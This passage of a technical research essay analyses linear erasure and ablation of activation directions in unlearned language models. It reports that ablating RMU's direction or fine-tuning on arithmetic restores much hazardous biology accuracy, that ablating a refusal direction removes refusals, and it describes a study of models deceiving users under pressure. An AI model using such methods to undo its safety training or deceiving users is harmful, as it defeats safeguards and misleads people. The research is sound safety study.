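where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $w$ is the discriminant, scaled so that $w\cdot\delta = 1$. It uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In one of the paper's examples, group 1 consists of $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$, and group 0 of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The mean difference is $(0,2)$, so ablation sets every second coordinate to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE sets the second coordinate equal to the first, which changes every point by only 1. The means are equal either way, but LEACE preserves the part of the second coordinate that had nothing to do with the group.

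The choice of erasure method matters in real models. *LEACE* removed linear part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured how much worse they then predicted text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a second method that, for two groups, is the same as projecting out $\delta$. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. With the second method alone, the researchers would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. The damage from ablating an unlearning direction could be misleading in the same way, even if ablating a random direction of the same size does no harm.

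When the two groups are activations from a base model and its unlearned copy, the researcher knows which group each activation belongs to. A follow-up post from EleutherAI derives the smallest edit for that situation. With two groups, the edit shifts each group by a fixed multiple of $\delta$. Subtracting the mean difference from the unlearned model's activations closes the same gap by moving only that group.

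*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the two groups have equal means. Suppose the projections in one group are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and all four in the other are 0. Both groups average 0, but a random member of the first group has a higher projection than a random member of the second three times out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold at 0.5 would classify seven of the eight cases correctly. The theorem about equal means doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses.

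### Other layers, nonlinear codes and other prompts

Equal means at one layer and token position don't imply equal means anywhere else. Any edit changes the activations at all later layers, so *LEACE* warns that erasers fitted separately to each layer of the original model may fail when used together. It instead fits them from the first layer to the last, each on activations that the earlier erasers have changed. Attention can also bring in information from token positions that the edit didn't change.

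The layer where two groups separate best may not be the layer that affects behaviour most. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, the model's accuracy at filling in missing words fell most at layer 11. The paper cites previous work in which linear probes identified parts of speech best at earlier layers.

Information can also survive in a nonlinear form. Suppose one group consists of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the other of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both means are $(0,0)$, so there is no mean difference to remove. A later layer that computes $|h_1+h_2|$ gets 2 for every member of the first group and 0 for every member of the second, so a single direction then separates them perfectly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, report that in image classifiers, a quadratic reader could still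 recover information from the covariance after either LEACE or plain projection. *LEACE* covers only linear erasure and conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

Finally, the means are equal only over the full set of prompts used to fit $\delta$, and may differ within a subgroup or on other kinds of prompts. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that the edit equalised the overall means for women and men but not the means within each profession.

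Similarly, an unlearning direction fitted on multiple-choice questions about viruses may make the two models match on those questions but leave a difference on open-ended requests or on questions about bacteria.

### A confounded direction

Suppose, for illustration, that the group means are $(1,10)$ and $(0,0)$, and that only the first coordinate affects the model's answers. The second might be a harmless side effect of unlearning. The mean difference is $(1,10)$, so the direction $v = (1,10)/\sqrt{101}$ points almost entirely along the irrelevant coordinate.

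If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, $v$ separates the groups by 10 standard deviations. The first coordinate, which is the causal one, would give an AUROC of only about 0.76 on its own. A researcher comparing coordinates by separation would therefore choose the irrelevant one, even on held-out prompts.

Ablation looks successful on the group used to fit the direction, since it moves that group's mean from $(1,10)$ to $(0,0)$. The picture changes on prompts where the two coordinates come apart:

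| Activation | What it contains | After ablating $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | cause and side effect | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | cause only | (0.99, −0.10) |
| (0, 10) | side effect only | (−0.99, 0.10) |

Ablating the direction leaves a prompt at $(1,0)$ with 99% of its causal coordinate, so the model still fails on it. It also moves the causal coordinate of a prompt at $(0,10)$ from 0 to −0.99, even though the model was behaving normally on that prompt.

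Belrose's guarantee still holds in this example, though it is of little practical use. Steering along $v$ moves the causal coordinate in the right direction, but by only about 0.1 per unit of strength. Moving the causal coordinate by 1 this way also moves the irrelevant coordinate by 10.

The discriminant doesn't reliably help. If the second coordinate has a large within-group variance, such as 100, then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is $(1, 0.1)$, close to the causal direction. If it hardly varies within the groups, the discriminant puts even more weight on it than the mean difference does. No calculation on the same activations can show which coordinate the model uses. The researcher needs prompts on which the coordinates differ, or an intervention that moves one of them at a time. Studies of refusal and sycophancy in real models have found such mismatches between how well a direction detects a behaviour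 and how well it changes that behaviour.

### An average that describes no single prompt

Even a direction free of confounds can capture little of the change. Suppose unlearning shifts the model's activation on each of 100 prompts by 1 along a shared direction and by 5 along a direction unique to that prompt, with all these directions perpendicular to one another. The squared length of each shift is $1^2 + 5^2 = 26$, so the shared direction accounts for 1/26 of it, or just under 4%.

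Averaging hides the size of the individual parts because they mostly cancel, while the shared part keeps its length of 1. The 100 individual parts, each of length 5, average to a vector of length $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$. The mean difference therefore has a cosine of 0.89 with the shared direction, but only about 0.22 with the shift of any one prompt.

How well the shared direction separates the two models depends on the noise along it. If the standard deviation there is 0.1, the models are 10 standard deviations apart and the separation is almost perfect. If it is 1, the AUROC drops to 0.76. The size of the individual shifts does not affect either figure.

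Ablating the shared direction leaves a shift of length 5, which is 98% of the original. If the individual parts suppress the answers, the model will still fail after the ablation. If the later layers respond only to the shared direction, the ablation will bring back every answer, even though it removes only 4% of the squared shift. The direction's share of the shift therefore doesn't show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

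An easy check for this situation is to compare the length of the mean shift with the typical length of a single prompt's shift. The ratio here is about 0.22, but it would be 1 if all the prompts shifted in the same direction. The cosine between two prompts' shifts, 1/26 here, gives much the same information. These checks are also worth running on real unlearned models, where prompts about different forgotten entities may shift in different directions.

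### Nonlinear triggers and rebuilt directions

Even if a direction carries the behaviour, it does not specify when the model adds it. Suppose the unlearned model adds a vector of length 10 along $v$ only when a prompt both concerns virology and asks for a procedure, which is true of one prompt in ten. The average shift is 1, although each prompt's shift is either 10 or 0. Subtracting the mean difference from every prompt's activation would leave a shift of 9 on the prompts that meet both conditions and introduce an error of 1 on all the others.

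With little noise, the AUROC between the two models would be only 0.55, because nine-tenths of the prompts don't move. Here $v$ separates the groups poorly but still accounts for the entire effect. Weak separation is therefore not enough to dismiss a direction, especially if a few prompts have very large projections.

Steering the base model by adding $10v$ will make it fail on any prompt, including recipe requests that the unlearned model would answer well. The experiment therefore reproduces the failure without its trigger, which is two features occurring together. A single linear score may capture that combination badly.

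Later layers can also undo an ablation. Suppose layer 10 computes $v$ from other coordinates that encode the topic as virology, and layer 12 repeats the computation. Ablating $v$ just after layer 10 leaves those coordinates in the residual stream, so layer 12 writes $v$ again and the model keeps giving wrong answers. A researcher might then mistakenly conclude that $v$ was irrelevant.

Ablating $v$ at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali did, prevents this failure, but a later layer can still write the same information along a different direction, as in the example with $|h_1+h_2|$. A researcher should therefore recompute the mean difference at each later layer during the ablation before treating a null result as evidence against $v$. If the groups separate again along a new direction, the ablation has not removed the difference from the model.

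## Models unlearned with RMU and other methods, where removing the direction restores part of the accuracy

RMU is a good first test of unlearning directions on real models because its training loss specifies a direction in advance. If removing a mean difference can restore what a model lost, it should do so with RMU. Two informal posts report the main experiments. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) spent a few days on one pair of models, and a 2026 post covers six unlearned models. In the models trained with RMU, removing the direction restored more than half of the lost accuracy on biology questions. It is less clear how much usable knowledge the models regained.

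### The two terms of RMU's loss

Before training, Li and colleagues choose a layer and draw a random vector $u$, which then stays fixed. They draw each entry uniformly between 0 and 1 and scale the vector to length one. The loss has a term for forget-set text and a term for retain-set text, each averaged over tokens $t$:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\rm forget}\,\lVert h_{\rm new}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{pull towards } c\,u} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\rm retain}\,\lVert h_{\rm new}(t) - h_{\rm base}(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{stay where the base model was}}.$$

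The constant $c$ sets how far the target lies from the origin, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, which protects everything else. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$, and trained only the MLPs in layers 5 to 7. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The choice of $u$ hardly matters for forgetting. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that the growth in the activations' length caused the forgetting, and that a random target of the same length performed just as well. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced $u$ with a direction associated with truthfulness, and unlearning still worked. The resulting models also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the choice of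 direction can have side effects even if forgetting doesn't depend on it.

It helps to split the forget loss for a single activation $h$ into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it, $h_\perp$:

$$\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 = (h\cdot u - c)^2 + \lVert h_\perp\rVert^2.$$

Training can reduce the first part by adding a large amount of $u$, but it can reduce the second only by shrinking the rest of the activation, including whatever the base model had encoded about the prompt.

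Take $u = (1,0)$, $c = 10$ and a base activation of $(1,3)$, which gives a loss of $81 + 9 = 90$. Moving the activation to $(10,3)$ removes 90% of the loss without changing the second coordinate. Ablating $u$ then gives $(0,3)$, which keeps the 3 for later layers to use. Moving the activation to $(10,0)$ instead removes the whole loss, and ablating $u$ then gives $(0,0)$. Both models have a large component along $u$ and would probably produce nonsense, but ablation can help only the first.

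*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing all forget-set activations to a single point, which corresponds to $(10,0)$. If training achieved this on every hazardous prompt, the activations at that layer would be identical and no edit to them could bring back an answer. The accuracy that ablation restores therefore roughly measures how far training stopped short of the collapse.

A variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses the base model's own activation plus a random vector as the target. Training toward this target does not push $h_\perp$ to shrink. If the random vector were the same on every prompt and training reached the target, subtracting the mean difference would restore the base activations exactly.

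### Why a mean difference should find the random vector

Suppose RMU's training reaches its target on every forget-set prompt. The unlearned model's mean activation is then $c\,u$, and the difference in means is

$$d = c\,u - \mu_{\rm base}.$$

The mean difference $d$ points nearly along $u$ only if $c$ is large compared with the length of the base mean. If $\mu_{\rm base}$ is perpendicular to $u$ with length $m$, the cosine between $d$ and $u$ is $c/\sqrt{c^2+m^2}$, which is 0.95 for $c = 3m$, 0.71 for $c = m$ and 0.32 for $c = m/3$. If training just adds a multiple of $u$, as in the move from $(1,3)$ to $(10,3)$, the mean difference is exactly parallel to $u$ however small the shift is.

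A small $c$ can also keep the forget loss from converging during training. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, which examines how $c$ affects the alignment between forget-set activations and $u$, reports that this happens when the activations are longer than $c$. RMU is therefore less effective in middle and late layers, where activations are larger, as the paper's experiments found. Adaptive RMU avoids this problem by setting the target's length in proportion to the base activation's length.

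The way Li and colleagues draw $u$ has a consequence that is easy to overlook. All its entries are positive, so two independent draws point in broadly similar directions. The average product of two such entries is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3, which makes the expected cosine

$$\frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75.$$

Independent random directions have a cosine similarity of about 0 when they are drawn from a distribution centred on zero. RMU doesn't draw its random vector $u$ from such a distribution, so its directions for biology and cybersecurity can be similar without a shared unlearning mechanism. A control direction also needs to come from a distribution centred on zero, because otherwise it overlaps with $u$ and may repair part of the model by itself.

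### Removing the direction from Zephyr-7B

Arditi and Chughtai compared Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model produced strings of line breaks and repeated words. Arditi and Chughtai recorded both models' activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7, where the RMU loss applied. The RMU model's activations also had a much larger norm from that point. One would expect both changes if the model adds a large vector to the residual stream just before layer 8.

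They then ran both models on a set of hazardous prompts and computed separate differences in means for biology and cybersecurity. In the RMU model they ablated both directions at once, at every layer, though later papers often describe this as removing a single direction.

The model went back to writing coherent text, and its activations became similar to the base model's in both direction and length. To see whether knowledge had returned along with fluency, they measured accuracy on WMDP. The gap recovered is

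$$\frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy of the unlearned model}}{\text{accuracy of the base model} - \text{accuracy of the unlearned model}}.$$

Removing the direction restored about 71% of the accuracy lost to unlearning in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Given the accuracies Li and colleagues published, this would raise biology from 31% to about 54%, compared with 64% in the base model, and cybersecurity from 28% to about 35%, compared with 44%.

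Li and colleagues had reported evidence that seemed to point the other way. They trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the RMU models' activations, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially, though they allowed that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The ablation result suggests a reason for the probes' failure. A model computes an answer layer by layer, so if a large random vector disrupts the later layers, they may never compute the answer that the probes were trained to read, even if the weights still contain what is needed to do so.

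Arditi and Chughtai did not report a random-direction control or MMLU accuracy after the ablation. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), another informal post, based on an undergraduate thesis, reports both for a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. It averages the biology and cybersecurity directions and ablates the result, using a random direction perpendicular to that average as the control.

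| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP-Bio (%) | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| After RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| RMU, direction ablated | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| RMU, random direction ablated | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |

Ablating the direction recovers about three-quarters of the biology gap, and ablating the random direction recovers none of it. The two-thirds recovery in cybersecurity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the base model scored only 10 points above chance. RMU also lowered this model's MMLU score by 6 points, and the ablation restored 4 of them, so part of the biology gain could come from repairing general damage. It can't be a large part, because biology accuracy rose by 25 points.

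The biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine above 0.8 at many layers, which duahaulaplanh interprets as a shared mechanism for shallow unlearning. But the cosine should be about 0.75 even if training drew a separate $u$ for each subject, and the directions should agree if it used the same $u$ for both. The cross-subject ablations are more informative. Ablating the cybersecurity direction recovered 69% of the biology gap, but ablating the biology direction recovered only 34% of the cybersecurity gap.

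The post also includes a steering test, in which adding the direction to the base model raised the score of a probe trained to recognise activations that lead to incoherent output. The higher score is limited evidence that the output changed, because the probe is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and a vector added a few layers earlier can raise that sum without changing the text. Measuring the steered model's accuracy or reading its answers would have been a stronger test.

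### Shallow and deep unlearning

Arditi and Chughtai divide RMU's effect into a shallow part, which is reversed by removing the direction, and a deep part, which remains. On Zephyr-7B, the deep part accounts for 29% of the accuracy gap in biology and 55% of the gap in cybersecurity.

Arditi and Chughtai suggest that accuracy recovers only partly because of how RMU's code changes the MLPs. An MLP neuron has input weights, which determine when it becomes active, and output weights, which are the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. According to them, the code changes only the output weights. The neurons that are active on hazardous text would then be the easiest ones to use for writing $u$. If those neurons had previously helped the model answer, changing their output towards $u$ would destroy that contribution, and ablating $u$ wouldn't restore it.

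Whether it would depends on how training changes the neuron. Suppose a neuron originally writes the vector $w$:

- If training changes its output to $w + b\,u$, ablating $u$ leaves $w$ without its small component along $u$. Nearly all of the old contribution survives.
- If training changes its output to $b\,u$, ablating $u$ leaves nothing.

The forget loss favours the second change, because its $\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2$ term penalises whatever remains of $w$ on forget-set text. The retain loss opposes this change if the neuron is also active on Wikipedia articles. We therefore expect a mixture, with $w$ reduced most in neurons that are active mostly on hazardous text.

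Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary experiments on the idea were inconclusive. The deep part also has less interesting possible explanations. Their directions are estimates of $u$ from a finite set of prompts, so ablating them may leave some of $u$ behind. Setting the component to zero could also do damage of its own, which they could easily have checked by resetting it to the base model's mean instead.

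### What triggers the direction

Even if ablating $u$ restored all of the accuracy, it wouldn't show which prompts cause the trained weights to write $u$, because ablation deletes the vector wherever it appears. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) interprets Arditi and Chughtai's result as a two-step process in which the model detects a harmful prompt and then adds a large vector that overwrites the residual stream. Arditi and Chughtai's experiments mainly concern the second step.

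The way RMU changes the weights narrows down where the detection happens. RMU leaves everything below layer 5 of Zephyr-7B unchanged. If the code also leaves the input weights unchanged, then every neuron in layer 5 has the same activation as in the base model on any given text. The earliest part of the trigger must therefore consist of neurons that the base model already had, and training only determines which of them write $u$.

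duahaulaplanh has some evidence on what these existing features represent. The method asks which small changes to the activation at layer 5 would most increase the component along the RMU direction at layer 10. It then compares those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, which researchers label by the text that activates them. In the base model, the closest features concerned syntax, programming and statistics. In the RMU model, they included words related to infectious diseases and terms from medical imaging. That fits a trigger built from ordinary biology features, but it is a statement about small hypothetical changes. Removing those features on real prompts and measuring whether $u$ disappears would be a direct test.

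The trigger also seems crude. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears, the model distorts its activations on all the tokens that follow. Li and colleagues' MMLU results fit this description. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology lost only 5 points, and college computer science lost 1. A Wikipedia retain set contains little that would teach the model to tell dangerous virology from textbook virology, so one would expect the trigger to respond to both.

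In RMU, then, the written vector is arbitrary, and the detection step makes the unlearning selective. This needn't hold for other methods. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* tests a method in which selected features detect the topic and the model adds a large multiple of each detected feature's own vector. When the researchers kept the detectors but replaced the added vectors with random ones, unlearning became substantially worse and did more harm to the model's predictions on other text. This may be because RMU trains the weights to prevent its random vector from harming performance on the retain set, while this method involves no such training.

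### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B

In the 2026 post, a participant in a short AI safety project programme tests whether the same ablation works beyond RMU, using six publicly available versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on the WMDP biology material. One was unlearned with RMU and another with ILU-RMU, which adds a penalty intended to make the unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Two more were unlearned with NPO and NPO-ILU, which adds the same penalty to NPO. The last two were unlearned with GradDiff and with IDK-AP, a form of IDK training that also preserves the model's answers to other questions.

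We should expect different results from the first two methods than from the other four. RMU and NPO represent the two main approaches to unlearning (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*). The losses of NPO, GradDiff and IDK-AP contain no vector $u$, so their effect need not run along a common direction.

The tester computed the mean difference between the base and unlearned models on forget-set prompts and ablated it. For the four methods without a target vector, the tester tried 16 combinations of layer and token-pooling method. The base model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 73.2%.

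| Method | Share of the gap recovered | Accuracy before ablation (%) | Best accuracy after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3 | 57.9 |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0 | 53.9 |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| GradDiff | none confirmed | – | – |
| NPO-ILU | none confirmed | – | – |

Ablating random directions or a matched control direction produced no significant recovery. MMLU accuracy stayed flat after the ablation, unlike in the Gemma experiment, so a general improvement can't explain the gains. The RMU result replicates Arditi and Chughtai on a different model, with controls that the original lacked. The recovery is lower than their 71%, but the models differ, and the training settings may too.

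Taking the best of 16 attempts inflates the result, though probably not by enough to matter. If an ablation randomly changed whether the model was right on 30% of the roughly 1,270 questions, accuracy would typically move by about 1.5 points, and the best of 16 independent attempts would gain about 3. IDK-AP gained 7 points and NPO gained 30.

The NPO result is harder to interpret for another reason. This model writes incoherent text whatever the prompt, yet ablation lifts its accuracy to 56.4%. The benchmark counts the most probable of the four answer options as the model's answer, so the model can answer correctly even though nobody could get useful biology out of it by asking it questions. The ablation may have uncovered knowledge that the model can't put into words, or it may have shifted the probabilities in some way that has little to do with knowledge.

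The two failures are weak evidence that no suitable direction exists. The GradDiff model's MMLU accuracy is 24.9%, no better than guessing, so general damage alone could keep its WMDP accuracy low. Ablating one direction would have to repair the whole model before any of its biology knowledge could reappear. The RMU model also comes from a different group than the other five, so it is risky to rank the methods by how much accuracy ablation restores.

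A direction that separates the base and unlearned models would not have been enough to predict these results. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell models unlearned with RMU and NPO from their originals, and reached over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. On such prompts, their RMU version of Yi-34B, a larger open model, still answered coherently and about as fluently as the original. Unlearning had changed the activations enough for a classifier to detect the change, but had no obvious effect on the answers.

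### A refusal direction that restores no knowledge

An unlearned model might fail biology questions because it refuses to answer them. The 2026 post tests this with a second direction, which controls refusal and is found by comparing harmful with harmless prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* showed that ablating such a direction makes many chat models comply with harmful requests.

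The tester first checked whether each direction controlled refusal, using harmful requests that weren't used to compute it. Only the ILU-RMU model clearly passed. Ablating the direction in that model lowered its refusal rate from 98% to 0% but didn't improve its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains of more than 1.4 points. Ablating the base-versus-unlearned direction in the same model raised accuracy by 23.6 points.

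Because the intervention did change the behaviour it targeted, this null result rules out refusal as the main reason for this model's wrong answers. It also shows that a direction with near-total control over one behaviour can have no measurable effect on another.

The results for the other five models don't support the same conclusion. In the RMU model, ablation only partly reduced refusals. The IDK-AP model didn't refuse the harmful requests even before ablation, although the original Llama refuses 98% of them. The remaining three wrote text too degraded to score reliably for refusal. It is a little worrying that training a model to forget biology can also stop it from refusing harmful requests in general, and that neither WMDP nor MMLU would reveal this.

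### Benchmark recovery and sound answers

Multiple-choice accuracy can rise for reasons other than recovered knowledge, so the tester had the two RMU-type models write explanations for a sample of questions on which ablation had changed the answer. The tester sorted the explanations by whether they supported the correct option, failed to support it, or contradicted it.

| Model and questions | Sound | No support for the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
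|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, answer changed | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, answer changed | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the changed answers came with sound reasoning. In the original Llama, only about 7% of explanations were contradictory.

Guessing would produce some unsound answers. Suppose the RMU model guesses on every question, while the ablated model knows 38% of the answers and guesses on the rest. The ablated model's accuracy would be $0.38 + 0.62\times 0.25 \approx 0.54$, close to the 53.9% in the experiment. About 29% of the questions that changed from wrong to right would then be lucky guesses ($0.155/0.535$), and the model would know the answers to the other 71%. The 40% with sound reasoning is well below that.

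The questions that the model got right both before and after the ablation are a useful comparison, because the ablation didn't cause those correct answers. Only 60–63% of the explanations for them were sound, so much of the bad reasoning comes from the unlearned models themselves. The samples are also small. All the percentages are consistent with samples of 30. At that size, the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 25% to 58%, and the difference between 40% and 63% could be chance.

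A cautious reading is that ablation restores some real knowledge to the RMU models, but considerably less than recovering 57–61% of the accuracy gap suggests. Arditi and Chughtai noticed something similar with Zephyr-7B. The ablated model wrote fluently on hazardous topics but often gave different answers from the base model.

### What fine-tuning recovers

The deep part of RMU could be knowledge that training deleted, or knowledge that is still in the model but that ablating one direction doesn't restore. Fine-tuning can help distinguish these possibilities if the training data doesn't contain the missing knowledge. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restores an RMU model's performance on WMDP-Cyber, but that experiment doesn't show whether the model recovered the old knowledge or learned it again. Chen and colleagues note that later adversarial studies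 have often recovered information that unlearning had supposedly removed.

The 2026 post instead fine-tunes all six models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before and after (%) | MMLU before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
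| GradDiff | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |

Arithmetic training closes 92% of the RMU model's gap to the base model, leaving it less than 4 points short, compared with 19 points after ablation. Arithmetic problems contain no virology, so most of what ablation failed to restore must still have been in the weights. For this model, "deep" seems to mean harder to reach rather than deleted. MMLU accuracy fell slightly, so a general improvement doesn't explain the recovery, though it may well explain GradDiff's.

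This is also some evidence against the idea of repurposed neurons. If RMU had overwritten output weights that contained biological facts, training on arithmetic problems couldn't have restored them. The idea could still be right if the overwritten weights did something more general, such as keeping activations in a form that later layers can process, which training on almost any text might repair. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a related explanation, arguing that RMU's training signal lies largely along the directions in which activations vary most, and that changes along those directions are easy to reverse. The paper therefore proposes a version of RMU that concentrates the signal on directions with little variation.

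By contrast, fine-tuning raises ILU-RMU's accuracy to 57.8%, almost the same as ablation did (57.9%). The knowledge behind the remaining 15 points may be gone, or the added penalty may have protected the suppression against fine-tuning, as its designers intended. Applying both interventions to the same model would help to decide between these explanations, since accuracy would rise further if each recovers knowledge that the other misses.

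The caution about multiple-choice accuracy also applies to fine-tuning. In a smaller check of written answers, a similar share of the reasoning was unsound, though the tester knew which model had written each answer. NPO-ILU gained 17 points but still wrote incoherent text, so its higher score probably comes more from a change in how it ranks the options than from recovered knowledge.

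## Unlearned deception, where early layers keep the old direction and late layers reverse it

RMU's loss specifies a vector in advance, so there is a definite vector for a mean difference to recover. Training that removes a behaviour usually has no such target. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna trained two models to stop misleading users under pressure, and the behaviour almost disappeared. A probe could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones nearly as well as before, but in a late layer, activations on the pressured prompts had moved a long way back along the old mean difference. The experiment didn't test whether this movement stopped the deception.

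### The behaviour and the paired prompts

Tang and Khanna call a model's statement deceptive when the model contradicts it in a neutral setting. In one of their examples, the model correctly answers Darwin when asked which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942. They then add a system prompt that makes agreeing with the user the assistant's most important objective. When the user suggests Sydney, the model confirms that it was Sydney.

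The pressured version of the prompt is $c^+$ and the neutral version is $c^-$. Most pairs follow this pattern, a form of sycophancy. The others come from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and instruct the model, for example, to represent a drug company to a journalist.

The forget set includes a pair only if the model gives an honest answer under $c^-$ and a deceptive one under $c^+$. The model therefore already has the knowledge to answer honestly, and training should remove only the link between the pressure and the false answer. Both models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1 from here on), write out their reasoning before the visible answer. The sycophancy template produced a usable pair for 36.5% of candidate questions on QwQ and 17.6% on R1.

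### Training on the neutral answer

The activation measurements concern a method that Tang and Khanna call counterfactual distillation. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_i \log \pi_\theta\bigl(y_i \mid x_i, c_i^+\bigr), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_0\bigl(\cdot \mid x_i, c_i^-\bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is the question, $\pi_0$ the base model and $y_i$ the reasoning and answer that the base model wrote under the neutral version. Training then makes that same text likely under pressure. The loss is lowest when the trained model responds to $c^+$ exactly as the base model responds to $c^-$.

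| | QwQ before → after | R1 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive under pressure (%) | 66.6 → 0.7 | 50.4 → 2.5 |
| Correct under pressure (%) | 2.4 → 75.9 | 7.5 → 53.3 |
| Correct under neutral prompt (%) | 70.3 → 74.8 | 46.7 → 54.2 |
| Harmless system instructions followed (%) | 94.2 → 74.8 | 82.4 → 54.8 |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| Pressured reasoning that mentions the user (%) | 99.8 → 34 | 91 → 14 |

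On held-out questions, accuracy under pressure rose to about the neutral level, which is what the loss trains for. The measured starting rates of deception are probably too low, because an audit found deception in 25 of 60 base-model answers that the automatic detector had not flagged. A language model did the judging, and its judgments were not checked against those of human judges.

The lower half of the table shows a side effect. The target text came from a prompt without the pressure, so training also taught the models to respond as if the system prompt weren't there. They revealed surprise parties and stopped following formatting instructions. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness, and GSM8K and MMLU scores didn't reveal it.

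The paper's own method, PACT, starts the target reasoning with a sentence in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it. It also trains on the base model's responses to harmless system prompts. Deception fell about as far, to 1.0% on QwQ and 2.5% on R1, while QwQ kept 28 of the 30 secrets and R1 kept 25.

### What the probe and the layer-8 direction show

Tang and Khanna recorded activations in the base and unlearned models at the last token of each held-out prompt, under both conditions. A logistic probe separated $c^+$ from $c^-$ with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.99 in the base models and 0.93–0.99 after counterfactual distillation.

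The unlearned models' activations therefore still depend on the condition. This dependence is easy to produce, because one prompt contains an instruction and a suggested answer that the other lacks, and attention carries traces of earlier text to the last token. The probe could be detecting only that one prompt is longer. Although separation barely changed, the behaviour that depended on the condition nearly vanished. In the table, the models seldom mentioned the user and ignored many instructions, which suggests that they largely stopped using the difference.

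The result does rule out one explanation, which is that training made the two conditions indistinguishable inside the model.

At layer 8, the mean difference between $c^+$ and $c^-$ in the unlearned model had a cosine similarity with the base model's of 0.88 on QwQ and 0.95 on R1. The angles are about 28° and 18°, which is close agreement for vectors with thousands of entries. Training could have changed this direction because it adjusted the attention and MLP weights in every layer, whereas Kaleem froze the lower layers of the suppressed models. Still, early layers may encode an added system prompt in much the same way after almost any light fine-tuning. Without the same measurement on a model fine-tuned for something unrelated, we can't tell whether keeping the direction is specific to unlearning deception.

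### What the change of sign at layer 56 shows

At layer 56 of 64, the average projection of the pressured activations onto the base model's mean difference moved from +176 to −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on R1, similar shifts of 347 and 336. After unlearning, activations on pressured prompts at this layer lie elsewhere along the direction that distinguished those prompts in the base model. Each layer has its own mean difference, so this doesn't mean that the layer-8 direction has reversed.

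The change of sign looks dramatic, but zero has no special meaning on this scale, for the same reason that setting a component to zero can be a poor ablation. What matters is where the neutral prompts lie, and the paper doesn't report their projections. Several quite different situations would fit the QwQ figures:

| Neutral mean before | Neutral mean after | What happened to the pressured prompts |
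|---|---|---|
| −171 | −171 | They moved to where the neutral prompts are |
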